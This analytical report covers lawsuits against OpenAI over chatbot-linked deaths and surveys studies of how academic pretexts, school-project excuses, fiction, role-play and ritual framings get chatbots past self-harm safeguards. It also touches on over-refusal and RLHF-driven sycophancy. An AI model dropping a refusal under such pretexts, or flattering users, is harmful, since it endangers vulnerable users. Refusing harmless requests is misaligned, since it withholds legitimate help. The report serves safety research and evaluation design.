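Most of the private lawsuits against OpenAI are now in one California proceeding, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Coordination lets a single judge manage the shared legal questions and the exchange of evidence, while each family keeps its own case. Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordination of twelve lawsuits, including Raine and Gray, on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over.

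The Judicial Council then placed the cases in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs. The group said the cases arose from GPT-4o, though that may not be true of every newer case. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides. In August he appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to work together without undue delay, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant.

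The proceeding has since grown. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more lawsuits on October 14, including Habib's, and expected them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). On December 1, Focal News, a small local site, put the total at 33. That count is best treated as approximate, but it is plausible given the twelve cases in February and later filings.

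A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under product liability law, a plaintiff can win by proving a defect without proving carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so this law does not apply. The families argue that choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are design defects. If product liability law applies, the Raines could argue that ChatGPT's design was also defective because it accepted an unverified claim that a request was for fiction. Otherwise, they would have to rely on their other claims, such as negligence, and show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

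No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, and no trial date for the coordinated cases appears to be public. An earlier lawsuit, Garcia v. Character Technologies, might have provided some guidance. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, where users talk to fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let the design claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before the judge ruled on the merits, according to a lawyers' article on Mondaq.

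In April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss or pause a lawsuit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as, in effect, false advertising, because the states accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Some of the states also point out in their complaints that users can easily get around its safeguards. A state may not have to show that a chatbot caused a particular death to prove that a safety claim was misleading, so courts could rule on the safeguards without deciding what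 happened to Adam Raine.

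## Experiments that change the framing of a self-harm request

Raine's alleged exchange about a character happened once, and The Atlantic's reporters did not say how many conversations they tried. An experimenter can send a chatbot the same request many times, with and without a framing, and count the harmful replies. Several research teams have come close to doing this for self-harm, mostly with academic or educational pretexts, but no one appears to have tested a ritual framing this way.

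### The paired design

The experimenter writes a set of requests that a safe model should decline. Each request has two versions that seek the same information, one plain and one inside a framing. The experimenter sends both to the same version of a model, each in a new conversation, and graders mark every reply as harmful or safe. Models answer some requests more readily than others whatever the framing, so comparing the replies to each request's two versions removes that source of error.

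In an invented example with 200 pairs, the plain versions draw 6 harmful replies and the framed versions draw 46:

| | Framed reply harmful | Framed reply safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply harmful | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Plain reply safe | 42 | 152 | 194 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The failure rate was 23% with the framing and 3% without it, so the framing effect is 20 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard way to check whether chance could explain such a difference, uses only the pairs in which the two versions had different outcomes. Of these 44 pairs, 42 failed only when framed and 2 failed only when plain. If the framing made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to fail in either version, and the split would usually be close to 22 and 22.

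The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives (42 − 2)² ÷ (42 + 2) ≈ 36.4. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 42 to 2 arising by chance is about 1 in 9 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the framing effect, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, is about 14 to 26 percentage points.

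A tiny probability does not make up for a poor design. The 200 pairs need to come from 200 different requests. If the experimenter wrote only 10 requests and ran each one 20 times, replies to the same request would resemble each other, and the data could provide little more evidence than 10 pairs. A framed request is also usually longer than a plain one, so a careful experimenter would add a third version, the plain request padded with irrelevant text to the same length, to check whether length alone explains the difference.

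Experimenters should choose requests that the model sometimes refuses when asked plainly, because framing can't raise the response rate if the model always answers. They should also put some harmless requests in the same framings. A model that refused everything inside a story would show no rise in harmful answers, but novelists could not use it.

### Two scripts that turn academic

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested six chatbots with two multi-turn scripts, one of nine messages about self-harm and one of eleven about suicide. Each script opens with a direct first-person request, moves to a more general question, gives an academic purpose, and then asks for more and more detail. The user never retracts or explains the opening message. The Raine complaint describes a similar order, with a disclosure first and an impersonal purpose later.

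| Chatbot | Self-harm script | Suicide script |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, paid | Failed | Failed |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, free | Passed | Passed |
| Perplexity AI | Failed | Failed |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failed | Passed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Marked as failed | Passed |
| Pi AI | Passed | Passed |

The paid version of ChatGPT began to give "academic" information about suicide at the third message. It refused once, late in the script, but resumed when the user repeated that the question was academic. By the end it had organised the information and tailored it to a hypothetical person. In the self-harm script it wrote short personal stories containing practical details. A practising doctor reviewed the chatbots' claims and calculations and confirmed that the information could lead to lethal harm.

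Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, started to give surface-level information at the second message of the self-harm script. The user had not yet mentioned any academic purpose, so the academic framing did not cause that part of its failure. Gemini gave overviews of self-harm but declined to compile them into a list, explaining how someone could misuse it. Pi gave only sources of help.

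Claude's result is the doubtful one. Schoene and Canca marked it as failing the self-harm script, but they also wrote that it named no explicit methods or tools and gave only high-level academic information. A historian or a worried parent could reasonably expect to get that information. They acknowledged that they had set no quantitative threshold for failure, so a stricter or looser grader could have produced different results.

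The total is also inconsistent. Schoene and Canca wrote in their introduction that five of the six models gave enough information to answer the original query in at least one script, but their table shows four. The detailed descriptions support four at most, or three if Claude's general information is not counted.

The difference between the two versions of ChatGPT is surprising, since both were supposed to be running GPT-4o. The free test may have switched models partway through, because the free account had a usage limit after which the conversation continued on ChatGPT's standard model. The two plans could also have had different system prompts or memory settings. Or the difference could be due to chance, since Schoene and Canca reported no repeat runs. If GPT-4o failed a script half the time on both plans, a single run on each would give different results half the time.

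Six chatbots are too few to estimate how common the weakness is. For four failures in six, a standard 95% interval for the underlying failure rate runs from about 30% to 90%, and for three in six, from about 19% to 81%. Even these wide intervals are valid only if the six were a random sample of independent models, and two were versions of the same product.

Schoene and Canca also refined the wording of their scripts by trying it on several models until it drew out safety-relevant replies more consistently, and they made slight changes for individual chatbots. This gave the scripts an advantage that ordinary users lack. The method is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it cannot measure how often users run into one, because the researchers kept the wording that worked.

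The study had no control script in which the user kept asking for more detail without claiming an academic purpose. The academic claim probably mattered, because paid ChatGPT refused and then resumed answering when the user repeated the claim. But the user's persistence, politeness and shift from "I" to "someone" were all changing at the same time.

From these results, Schoene and Canca argued that once a user discloses an intention to self-harm, the safety response should become much harder to undo. They recognised that users could get around this by leaving out the disclosure and starting with the academic question. Their proposal would still help someone who discloses first and then tries to get past the refusal, as Raine allegedly did.

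### Simple pretexts on teenage accounts

In July 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online harm, registered three ChatGPT accounts for fictional 13-year-olds. One was depressed, one was fixated on losing weight, and one was interested in alcohol and drugs. For each persona, the researchers worked through 20 prepared prompts in a conversation of up to two hours. *Fake Friend* (2025), the group's report, says that when ChatGPT refused a request, the researchers could get an answer simply by claiming it was for a presentation, a school project or a friend.

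In the self-harm conversation, ChatGPT first responded to a question with sympathy and declined to help. When the researcher said it was for a presentation, ChatGPT gave the information, recast as advice on presenting the topic responsibly. It then kept answering under that pretext with few reminders. According to *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, an Associated Press story carried by PBS, reporters reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave warnings, then detailed, personalised plans.

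The group's most quoted number, 53%, comes from a separate test in which its researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through the API. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies harmful. For suicide and self-harm prompts, they labelled 176 of 400 replies harmful, or 44%. The test did not use the teenage accounts, so the model had no registered age for the user. The researchers also did not try pretexts systematically, so the 53% does not measure the effect of framing.

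The 20 suicide and self-harm prompts are not quite a plain baseline, because one already contained an educational purpose and three asked for a poem or a social media post. At least one was an ordinary health question. A reply counted as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it came with a warning. That standard is defensible for a 13-year-old, but it covers more than replies that give instructions.

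Whether GPT-4o gave a harmful reply through the API depended mostly on the prompt and only a little on chance. Of the 60 prompts, 36 produced all 638 harmful replies, in 720 attempts (89%), and the other 24 produced none in 480 attempts. Treating the 1,200 replies as independent would give a 95% interval of about 50% to 56% for the overall rate of harmful replies. Allowing for the grouping by prompt widens it to roughly 42% to 64%.

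One comparison in *Fake Friend* comes closer to measuring the effect of pretexts. In the ChatGPT app, where the researchers could add a pretext after a refusal, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply. Through the API, 36 led to at least one harmful reply, even though each prompt was run 20 times. The difference may be due to the pretexts, the earlier conversation, or ChatGPT's own system prompt, which the researchers suggested could make the model more compliant. They did not report which prompts led to harmful replies in both settings, so readers cannot count the mismatched pairs needed for McNemar's test.

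### Plain questions as a baseline

Ryan McBain of RAND, a research organisation, and his colleagues studied how chatbots respond to suicide-related questions without any jailbreak. They wrote 30 questions and had 13 clinicians rate how risky a direct answer to each would be. The ratings had five levels, from very low to very high, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). The researchers put every question to three models 100 times each, producing 9,000 replies. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*, they tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, through cloud services rather than the chatbot apps.

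ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three models declined the very-high-risk ones, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* Some questions asked about an unnamed "someone" rather than the user, so impersonal wording alone did not prevent refusals.

At the next level down, high risk, ChatGPT answered one question in all 100 attempts, one of the study's authors explained in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025). Claude answered some questions at that level. Gemini generally answered none, even at low risk, which is over-refusal.

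These results suggest that a framing experiment needs a plain version of each question for comparison. If a tester put the question that ChatGPT always answered into a story, ChatGPT would probably still answer it, and the tester might blame the story even though the plain question worked just as well. Without that comparison, a harmful answer to a framed request could be due to a gap in the model's ordinary safety training rather than the framing. Modest framing might do the most damage with high-risk questions, if a model already declines them inconsistently.

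### The same tests on newer models

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reran all three kinds of test on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They also tested Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six authors. Slingshot has a clear commercial interest in showing that general-purpose chatbots do worse than Ash, so the comparisons among OpenAI's models are safer to use.

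For the pretext test, the researchers took ten self-harm prompts from another report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. They sent each prompt plainly, recorded the reply, then said the request was for a presentation and recorded the next reply. They repeated this 100 times for each prompt on each model, and an automated grader judged the results.

| Model | Harmful replies, plain | Harmful replies, after the pretext | Change in points |
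|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% | +1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% | +10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% | −6 |
| Ash | 0.4% | 10% | +9.6 |

This comparison is close to the paired design, and the pretext had a smaller and less consistent effect than the teenage-account conversations would suggest. It hardly changed GPT-5's rate of harmful replies on self-harm, but raised the rate from 18% to 34% for eating disorders and from 31% to 45% for substance use. One plausible reason is that OpenAI had trained the model more thoroughly on self-harm. Ash had the lowest rates overall, but its increase on self-harm was about as large as GPT-5.1's.

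The changes are hard to interpret, though, because there were only ten prompts. If one prompt went from always safe to always harmful and the other nine stayed the same, the rate would rise by ten points. Stamatis and colleagues also always sent the pretext after the model's first reply. A control group that received a neutral second message, such as a request to continue, would show how much of the change comes from asking again.

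The figures for GPT-5.2 need particular caution. Stamatis and colleagues also wrote that the pretext made offers to continue the conversation more common across models, but their percentages for GPT-5.2 on self-harm fall from 90% to 23% with the pretext. At least one of these statements is wrong, and a labelling mistake could also affect the model's other results.

Their repeat of McBain's 30 questions shows that newer models do not always decline more often. At the high-risk level, GPT-5 gave direct answers in 34% of attempts, GPT-5.1 in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 56%. GPT-5.1 also directly answered one of the very-high-risk questions 81% of the time, whereas the three models McBain tested in 2024 declined every question at that level. These percentages are not rates of harm, because a direct answer can still be careful. But they differ enough that a plain baseline from one model cannot be used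 for another, even within the same series.

By contrast, the GPT-5 models responded safely almost every time when Stamatis and colleagues ran each of Schoene and Canca's academic jailbreak scripts 100 times per model. Yet GPT-5.1 had given harmful replies to 44% of the plain self-harm prompts in the pretext test. The scripts may be easier to recognize as dangerous because they begin with an explicit first-person request, while the pretext prompts were often less explicit. The two tests also used different definitions of harm.

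OpenAI may also have trained its models against the scripts. Schoene and Canca sent the company their results before publishing, and the wording has been public since 2025. A model can learn to handle known scripts without becoming safer on new ones. Stamatis and colleagues also included GPT-4o in this test, through the API, but their main text doesn't report its result, which could have helped show whether the paid version's original failure was typical or a chance result.

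### Religious language and the missing ritual test

The largest set of matched framings in this area contains no self-harm requests. For *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) wrote 653 ambiguous requests for support and put each one in a base version and five framings: record-keeping, a search for understanding, institutional procedure, liability, and a conversation with a supportive adviser. They tested seven small models that anyone can download.

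The experiments measured how far each model read hidden emotional problems into a message, not whether it gave dangerous information. The record-keeping framing led models to do this most, at a rate of 63% in one model, and the institutional framing generally led to less. (One sentence in the article describes record-keeping as having lower rates, but the other figures suggest the opposite.) The statistical analysis accounted for the framing and the model but not for which replies came from the same request, so it did not take full advantage of the matching.

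Bedoui and colleagues deliberately left out crisis language and direct statements about self-harm. Their results therefore cannot show whether an ordinary, non-adversarial framing would weaken a refusal, but they support the idea that it can change a model's reply to a person who may be struggling. The study also shows that it is practical to write hundreds of matched requests, far more than the ten or twenty in the self-harm tests.

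The best evidence on religious language still comes from Aquilina and colleagues, who ran each conversation once with a simulated user who held a delusional belief and once with a user who did not. In a result directly relevant to the Molech case, all four downloadable models endorsed spiritual or messianic beliefs more strongly than beliefs about a conscious AI or a romance with one. On a scale from 0 to 2, OLMo-3-7B averaged 1.45 for spiritual beliefs, compared with 0.77 and 1.07 for the other two.

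The effect on crisis responses was less uniform. Once users began to disclose self-harm or similar danger, OLMo referred those with spiritual beliefs to help in only 5% of its replies, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in effectively every reply. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 47%, compared with 32% for users who believed the AI was conscious. Each simulated person had only one type of belief, so differences between the types could partly reflect differences between the people.

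In one pair of conversations, a simulated man described the same self-injury at the same point. OLMo told him it was serious and urged him to call someone when he used no religious language, but when he presented it as a spiritual discipline, OLMo praised the idea and placed it in a tradition of meaningful suffering. Across the whole study, Aquilina and colleagues found that messages in the delusional version contained slightly more suicide-related language during the most dangerous phase, so weaker warning signs cannot explain the models' failure to respond.

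This is good evidence that religious language can change how some models respond to self-harm, but the simulated users were saying they were in danger, not asking for instructions.

No published experiment appears to have compared plain and ritual versions of the same request for self-harm information. None of these studies compares a plain request with a fictional or role-play version of it either, though both framings feature in the lawsuits and in The Atlantic's test of Gemini.

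An experiment on ritual framing would need to present each self-harm request in three ways: after a conversation about a ritual, after an equally long conversation about an ordinary subject, and on its own. The Atlantic's test lacked this matched pair of conversations. The experimenters would also have to decide in advance whether the chatbot or the user introduces the idea of injury. Testing 200 requests would produce 600 final replies to grade, compared with the 24,000 replies that Stamatis and colleagues graded in their pretext test alone.

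## Why safety training can fail when the framing changes

Nobody has run the ritual experiment, but researchers have explanations for why framing should matter. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the two best known of these, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, in *Jailbroken*. Other researchers think the model continues whatever character and genre the conversation has set up. The model may also be unable to tell who is asking. Several of these explanations can apply to the same conversation, but they require different fixes.

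### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to do several things at once, which Wei and colleagues listed as predicting text, following instructions and staying safe. A single reply can usually do all of them, but not when a user writes a message that makes a refusal an unlikely continuation of the text or a breach of some harmless instruction.

The conflict also appears in the mathematics of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective for the reinforcement-learning stage. Training looks for the model π that maximises

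E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the conversation so far and y is a reply. The reward r(x, y) is a score from a reward model, which developers train separately to predict which replies human raters would prefer. E is the average over the replies that the new model, π, produces. The model before this stage is π_ref, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref. β sets how heavily that movement counts against the new model.

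Developers have a good reason to include the KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the ideal model under reward alone would produce only the highest-scoring reply. But the penalty also preserves some of the earlier model's habits, including continuing a text in the way it began.

Korbak and colleagues also derived the best possible solution to the full objective. The trained model's probability for each reply is the earlier model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that every reply either complies or refuses, and that all replies of one kind get the same reward. Then the odds of complying (its probability divided by the probability of refusing) are

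new odds = earlier odds × exp((reward for complying − reward for refusing) ÷ β)

A framing can change both what the earlier model was likely to write and how the reward model scores the two kinds of reply. The table uses invented numbers, with β equal to 1.

| Request | Earlier chance of complying | Reward for complying minus reward for refusing | Chance of complying after training |
|---|---|---|---|
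| Plain | 50% | −5 | 0.7% |
| In a story, only the earlier chance changes | 90% | −5 | 5.7% |
| In a story, only the reward gap changes | 50% | −2 | 12% |
| In a story, both change | 90% | −2 | 55% |

The reward model scores the refusal higher in every row. In the last row, the trained model still complies more than half the time, because instructions are a natural continuation of the story and the reward model has learned from raters to score vivid fiction highly when it gives users what they ask for. The two effects multiply, so a developer who checked them separately could underestimate the danger.

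Lowering β to 0.5 would give the reward more weight and cut the share of harmful replies from 55% to 14%. This works only if the reward model scores refusals above harmful replies. If it scored a gripping harmful scene above a refusal, a lower β would make harmful replies more common.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. When they added harmless-looking instructions that barred the usual wording of a refusal, GPT-4 complied with 25% of the requests, up from 3%. When they reversed the instructions, it complied with none. Both versions added text, so the presence of extra text alone cannot explain the difference. However, the researchers counted any on-topic answer as compliance, even if it was poor or inaccurate.

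Wei and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence is indirect, because they could not see how either company had trained its models. They blamed the training objective, pointing to the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. That objective supports safety slightly more than they suggested. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its penalty compared the new model with a version that had already learned to imitate good replies, not with the raw text predictor. If that version already refused some requests, the penalty also helped to preserve those refusals. But OpenAI mixed in some of the original text-prediction training too, which does favour continuing the text. The leading companies no longer publish full details, as Lambert notes, so outsiders don't know how closely this objective matches the one used for ChatGPT in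 2025.

If competing objectives are the main cause, framings that put more pressure on the model to answer should produce more harmful responses, even when the framing is as familiar as a short story. Training on more stories would help only if the reward for withholding the dangerous part were large enough to outweigh that pressure.

### Mismatched generalisation

Training draws its prompts from a dataset, and no dataset contains everything people type. The solution above describes an ideal model that gets every conversation right, but a real model's behaviour in a conversation unlike its training prompts depends on how well its training generalises.

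Wei and colleagues proposed that a model's abilities extend to more kinds of requests than its refusals do. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than the safety examples, so a model will inevitably be able to understand and answer some requests that it has never learned to decline. Their clearest test rewrote requests in a computer encoding that turns ordinary sentences into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of these, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was more vulnerable in this test because it could read the encoding and its safety training did not reliably extend to encoded requests.

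Ceremonial English is much closer than encoded text to ordinary safety examples, so the argument is weaker for ritual prompts. Still, pretraining text includes a lot of scripture, mythology and occult writing, while safety examples about self-harm probably include very little.

The gap may also be in the reward model. If raters never compared replies to ritual requests, the reward model extrapolates when it scores such replies, and reinforcement learning could make the chatbot more likely to give the wrong one.

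Safety training can also fail in long conversations. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, each training episode has one prompt, one reply and one score, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. A reply that ends by offering another ceremony could therefore get a good score for its warmth, with no penalty for what happens if the user accepts. Some developers do train on longer exchanges.

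Developers can train a model to resist a particular framing, but other attacks may still work. The most successful role-play attack in *Jailbroken* worked on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. However, Claude also refused a harmless request made through the same role-play, and for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack still worked on Claude.

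Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) later reported a result in the same direction in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. An open OpenAI model that mostly resisted single techniques failed far more often when they combined several. The authors work for a security company and tested only one model. Their success rates match simple counts out of seven harm categories, which did not include self-harm. The result also doesn't separate the two failure modes, since combining techniques can make a prompt both less familiar and more insistent.

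If mismatched generalisation is the cause, a framing should have more effect the less it resembles the safety training examples, whether or not it pushes the model to answer. When a developer fixes one framing, similar ones should still get past the safety training. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Continuing the character

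Before developers had good ways to train assistants, they could make a text predictor hold a conversation by putting a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's message. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that the model then continues the text as that character would. The description is brief, so the conversation soon shapes the character more than the description does. A user can therefore draw the model into a different role "deliberately or unwittingly". The training data contains many such roles, in novels, screenplays and interviews.

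On this account, the model keeps several possible characters open during a conversation rather than choosing one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compared this to the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object may name a different one each time the user regenerates the final answer, though each fits all the answers already given. Similarly, the model could answer a first question about an ancient god as a lecturer, a novelist or a priest. Each further exchange makes some characters less likely, and after several pages of invocations, few of those remaining would stop to offer a helpline number.

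Shanahan and colleagues were describing models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and they said it was unclear how that training would affect their account. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extended the idea to trained chatbots. They argued that later training refines one character, the Assistant, and makes it the default, but that the model still draws on the characters it learned in pretraining.

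Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from earlier research, in which models trained to slip security flaws into code began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts openly asked for flawed code. Marks and colleagues compared this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The flawed code is the same, but the context changes what it implies about the character who wrote it. They were unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains.

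Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested something closer to a framing. They gave three downloadable models harmful questions, with and without instructions to adopt a persona likely to comply. The models gave harmful replies to 0.5–4.5% of the questions without the persona and 65–89% with it. But the dataset's creators had designed the personas to get compliance, and an instruction to stay in character also creates competing objectives, so the result fits either explanation.

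In another test, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in the first message and asked an unrelated harmful question in the second. A model playing a demon gave more harmful replies than one playing an angel, although both roles are about equally far from the ordinary assistant by the researchers' internal measure. Unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference, because both are familiar figures in religious writing.

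If the role-play account is right, the speaker should matter as much as the genre. A story narrated by a careful doctor should be safer than the same story narrated by a cult leader, even if the user wants the same information from both. A harmful reply should also read like its genre and express the attitudes the genre usually gives that kind of character.

### Uncertainty about intent

Even a perfectly trained model would respond somewhat differently when the framing changes, because the framing is also evidence about who is asking. For example, most people who ask for a dark scene in a story are writing a story.

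Suppose 10,000 people ask for dangerous detail in a fictional framing, and 1% of them (100 people) are at risk of using it on themselves. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that half of those at risk mentioned wanting to hurt themselves earlier in the conversation, while only 1% of the others did, perhaps because they were describing their past or speaking as a character. Then 50 people at risk and 99 others mentioned it, so someone who did has about a 34% chance (50 ÷ 149) of being at risk.

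Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one step. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 50 gives 50 to 99, or about 34%.

The right response also depends on the stakes. If there is a 1% chance that the user is at risk, the model should withhold the detail if giving it to someone at risk is more than 99 times as bad as withholding it from someone who isn't. At 34%, giving it needs to be only about twice as bad. A serious injury or death is surely more than 99 times as bad as a slightly vaguer scene, so a developer has good reason to make the model withhold the operational detail in both cases.

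The disclosure matters more for the rest of the reply. If the model stepped out of every dark story to ask whether the writer was all right, it would interrupt 99 people who were not at risk for each one who was. If it asked only after a disclosure, it would interrupt about two, a minor drawback compared with the benefit of reaching someone in danger.

A system that judges only the last message stays at 1%, whether it never received the earlier message or ignored it.

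In the example, a model that became careful only after a disclosure would still miss half the people it was meant to protect. Those 50 people are among the 9,851 who disclosed nothing, a group in which the risk is about 0.5%. Real clues also overlap, so multiplying their effects as if they were independent can badly overstate the risk. Nobody seems to have published a measured figure to replace the example's invented factor of 50.

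Schoene and Canca point out that distraction and delay can protect a person during an impulsive crisis. If so, withholding an answer can help even when the person could find the information elsewhere. That would weaken the common defence that a chatbot only repeats what is already public.

If uncertainty about the user's intent explains the failures, better evidence of that intent should prevent most of them. A clear disclosure should make the model's responses much more careful, whatever genre the user has chosen.

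### How agreement makes the problem worse

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong or unwise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) includes endorsement of views that users don't state directly but convey through the framing of a question or build up over several turns.

Researchers have proved that reinforcement learning makes agreement more common when agreeing replies are over-represented among those with high rewards. Raters can create this bias by preferring replies that affirm their own views, because the reward model learns from their choices. When optimisation is gentle, the increase in agreement is roughly proportional to p(1 − p) multiplied by the average extra reward for agreeing, where p is the earlier model's chance of agreeing. If p is 2%, p(1 − p) is 0.0196. If p is 50%, it is 0.25, nearly 13 times as large.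 For the same extra reward, training therefore increases agreement much more under a framing that leaves the earlier model undecided than under one where it was nearly certain to disagree.

Stronger optimisation can also make agreement more common, even if disagreement earns more reward on average. Shapira and colleagues showed that this can happen when a few agreeing replies earn extremely high rewards. A beautifully written ceremony might be one of those replies.

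Their theory concerns false beliefs, so applying it to self-harm is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a user preparing a ritual implies that the ritual is worth performing, and a user who claims an academic purpose wants the model to accept that claim.

OpenAI has described its training going wrong this way in the GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025. It wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI soon withdrew the update. Raine's alleged exchange about a character came a month before the update and The Atlantic published its article three months after, so the update cannot explain both. But the account shows that a developer can accidentally increase sycophancy through changes that each look beneficial.

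Sycophancy makes the other causes of failure worse, so it doesn't need to be listed as a separate one. It increases the reward for complying and for staying in whatever persona the user seems to enjoy. It can also lead the model to treat a user's stated purpose as fact rather than as one piece of evidence among several.

### Applying the explanations to the two cases

Mismatched generalisation best fits the start of the ritual conversations, since ChatGPT did give a crisis referral in response to a plain request. Competing objectives fit poorly there, because ChatGPT brought up injury without any instruction requiring it to. They could apply once the reporter had chosen that idea and asked a practical question, when ChatGPT's training to be helpful could outweigh its safety training.

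The role-play account explains why ChatGPT treated nervousness as a sign of seriousness, which the two failure modes do not. A guide in a story about initiation might respond that way. But ChatGPT also offered medical-sounding cautions and a calming exercise, which sound more like the ordinary assistant. Shanahan and colleagues could answer that the model was drawing on a mixture of characters. That may be right, but an account that allows any mixture is hard to refute.

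Uncertainty about intent can excuse only the early replies. A viewer's question about a god in a television show gives little cause for alarm. But by the time the user had picked an act of self-injury and said she was nervous, the warning was in her latest messages, so even a system with no memory of earlier messages would have received it.

Safety examples probably cover the academic pretext in Schoene and Canca's scripts much better than they cover rituals, because "it's for research" is one of the most obvious excuses a user could offer. Shida and colleagues class such pretexts under competing objectives, and paid ChatGPT's behavior supports them, though only in a single run. It withdrew its one late refusal after the user merely repeated the academic claim. The repetition carried almost no new information about intent, because a user would repeat the claim whether or not it was true.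 If the model had been responding to evidence of intent, its answer should hardly have changed, whereas pressure to help or agree might well have led it to drop the refusal.

Role-play is a weaker explanation here. ChatGPT did produce organised, academic-looking text, but Schoene and Canca noticed that it also used emojis that a reader could take as cheerful, which a scholar writing about suicide would not do. ChatGPT was probably still writing in its usual style, which was badly wrong for the subject.

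The simulated conversations in *Lost in Delusion* are also evidence that uncertainty about intent doesn't fully explain these failures. Under a delusional framing, the models detected the danger but acted on it less reliably.

A tester could separate the explanations by making one change at a time to a framed conversation that had produced a harmful reply:

| Explanation | What the tester changes | Predicted result |
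|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | The user says that a partial answer would be fine | Fewer harmful replies |
| Mismatched generalisation | The same ceremony appears in the plain style of ordinary safety examples | Fewer harmful replies |
| Role-play | A careful character replaces a reckless one | Fewer harmful replies |
| Uncertainty about intent | An earlier disclosure, previously missing, is visible to the model | Fewer harmful replies and more crisis referrals |

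The changes overlap somewhat, because a careful character might also create less pressure to answer. But permission to answer partially does not make the ceremony more familiar, so it should help little if the cause is mismatched generalisation. If the permission worked for the academic pretext but not for the ritual, the two cases would probably have different main causes.

### Is the model just doing what the user asked?

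One could object that nothing has failed and that researchers are calling ordinary obedience a defect. On this view, fiction, religious ritual and research are all legitimate, and the model helped with one of them as the user asked.

The objection is partly right. A model responds appropriately when it gives a student general information about self-harm, and Claude's result in Schoene and Canca's test may be an example. When developers treat a framing itself as dangerous, models can refuse harmless requests, as Claude v1.3 did.

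The objection fails for working self-harm instructions. OpenAI's rules already ranked the ban on enabling self-harm above any user request, so a model that gave such instructions was disobeying OpenAI. The objection also fits the ritual case badly, because at the decisive point the user had not asked for an idea that involved injury.

Because the model cannot verify a user's stated purpose, the developer has to choose one reply for everyone who sends the same words, whether the sender is a student writing a thesis or a person in despair. Withholding the dangerous part from everyone does not imply that the student is lying.

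## What measurements inside models show

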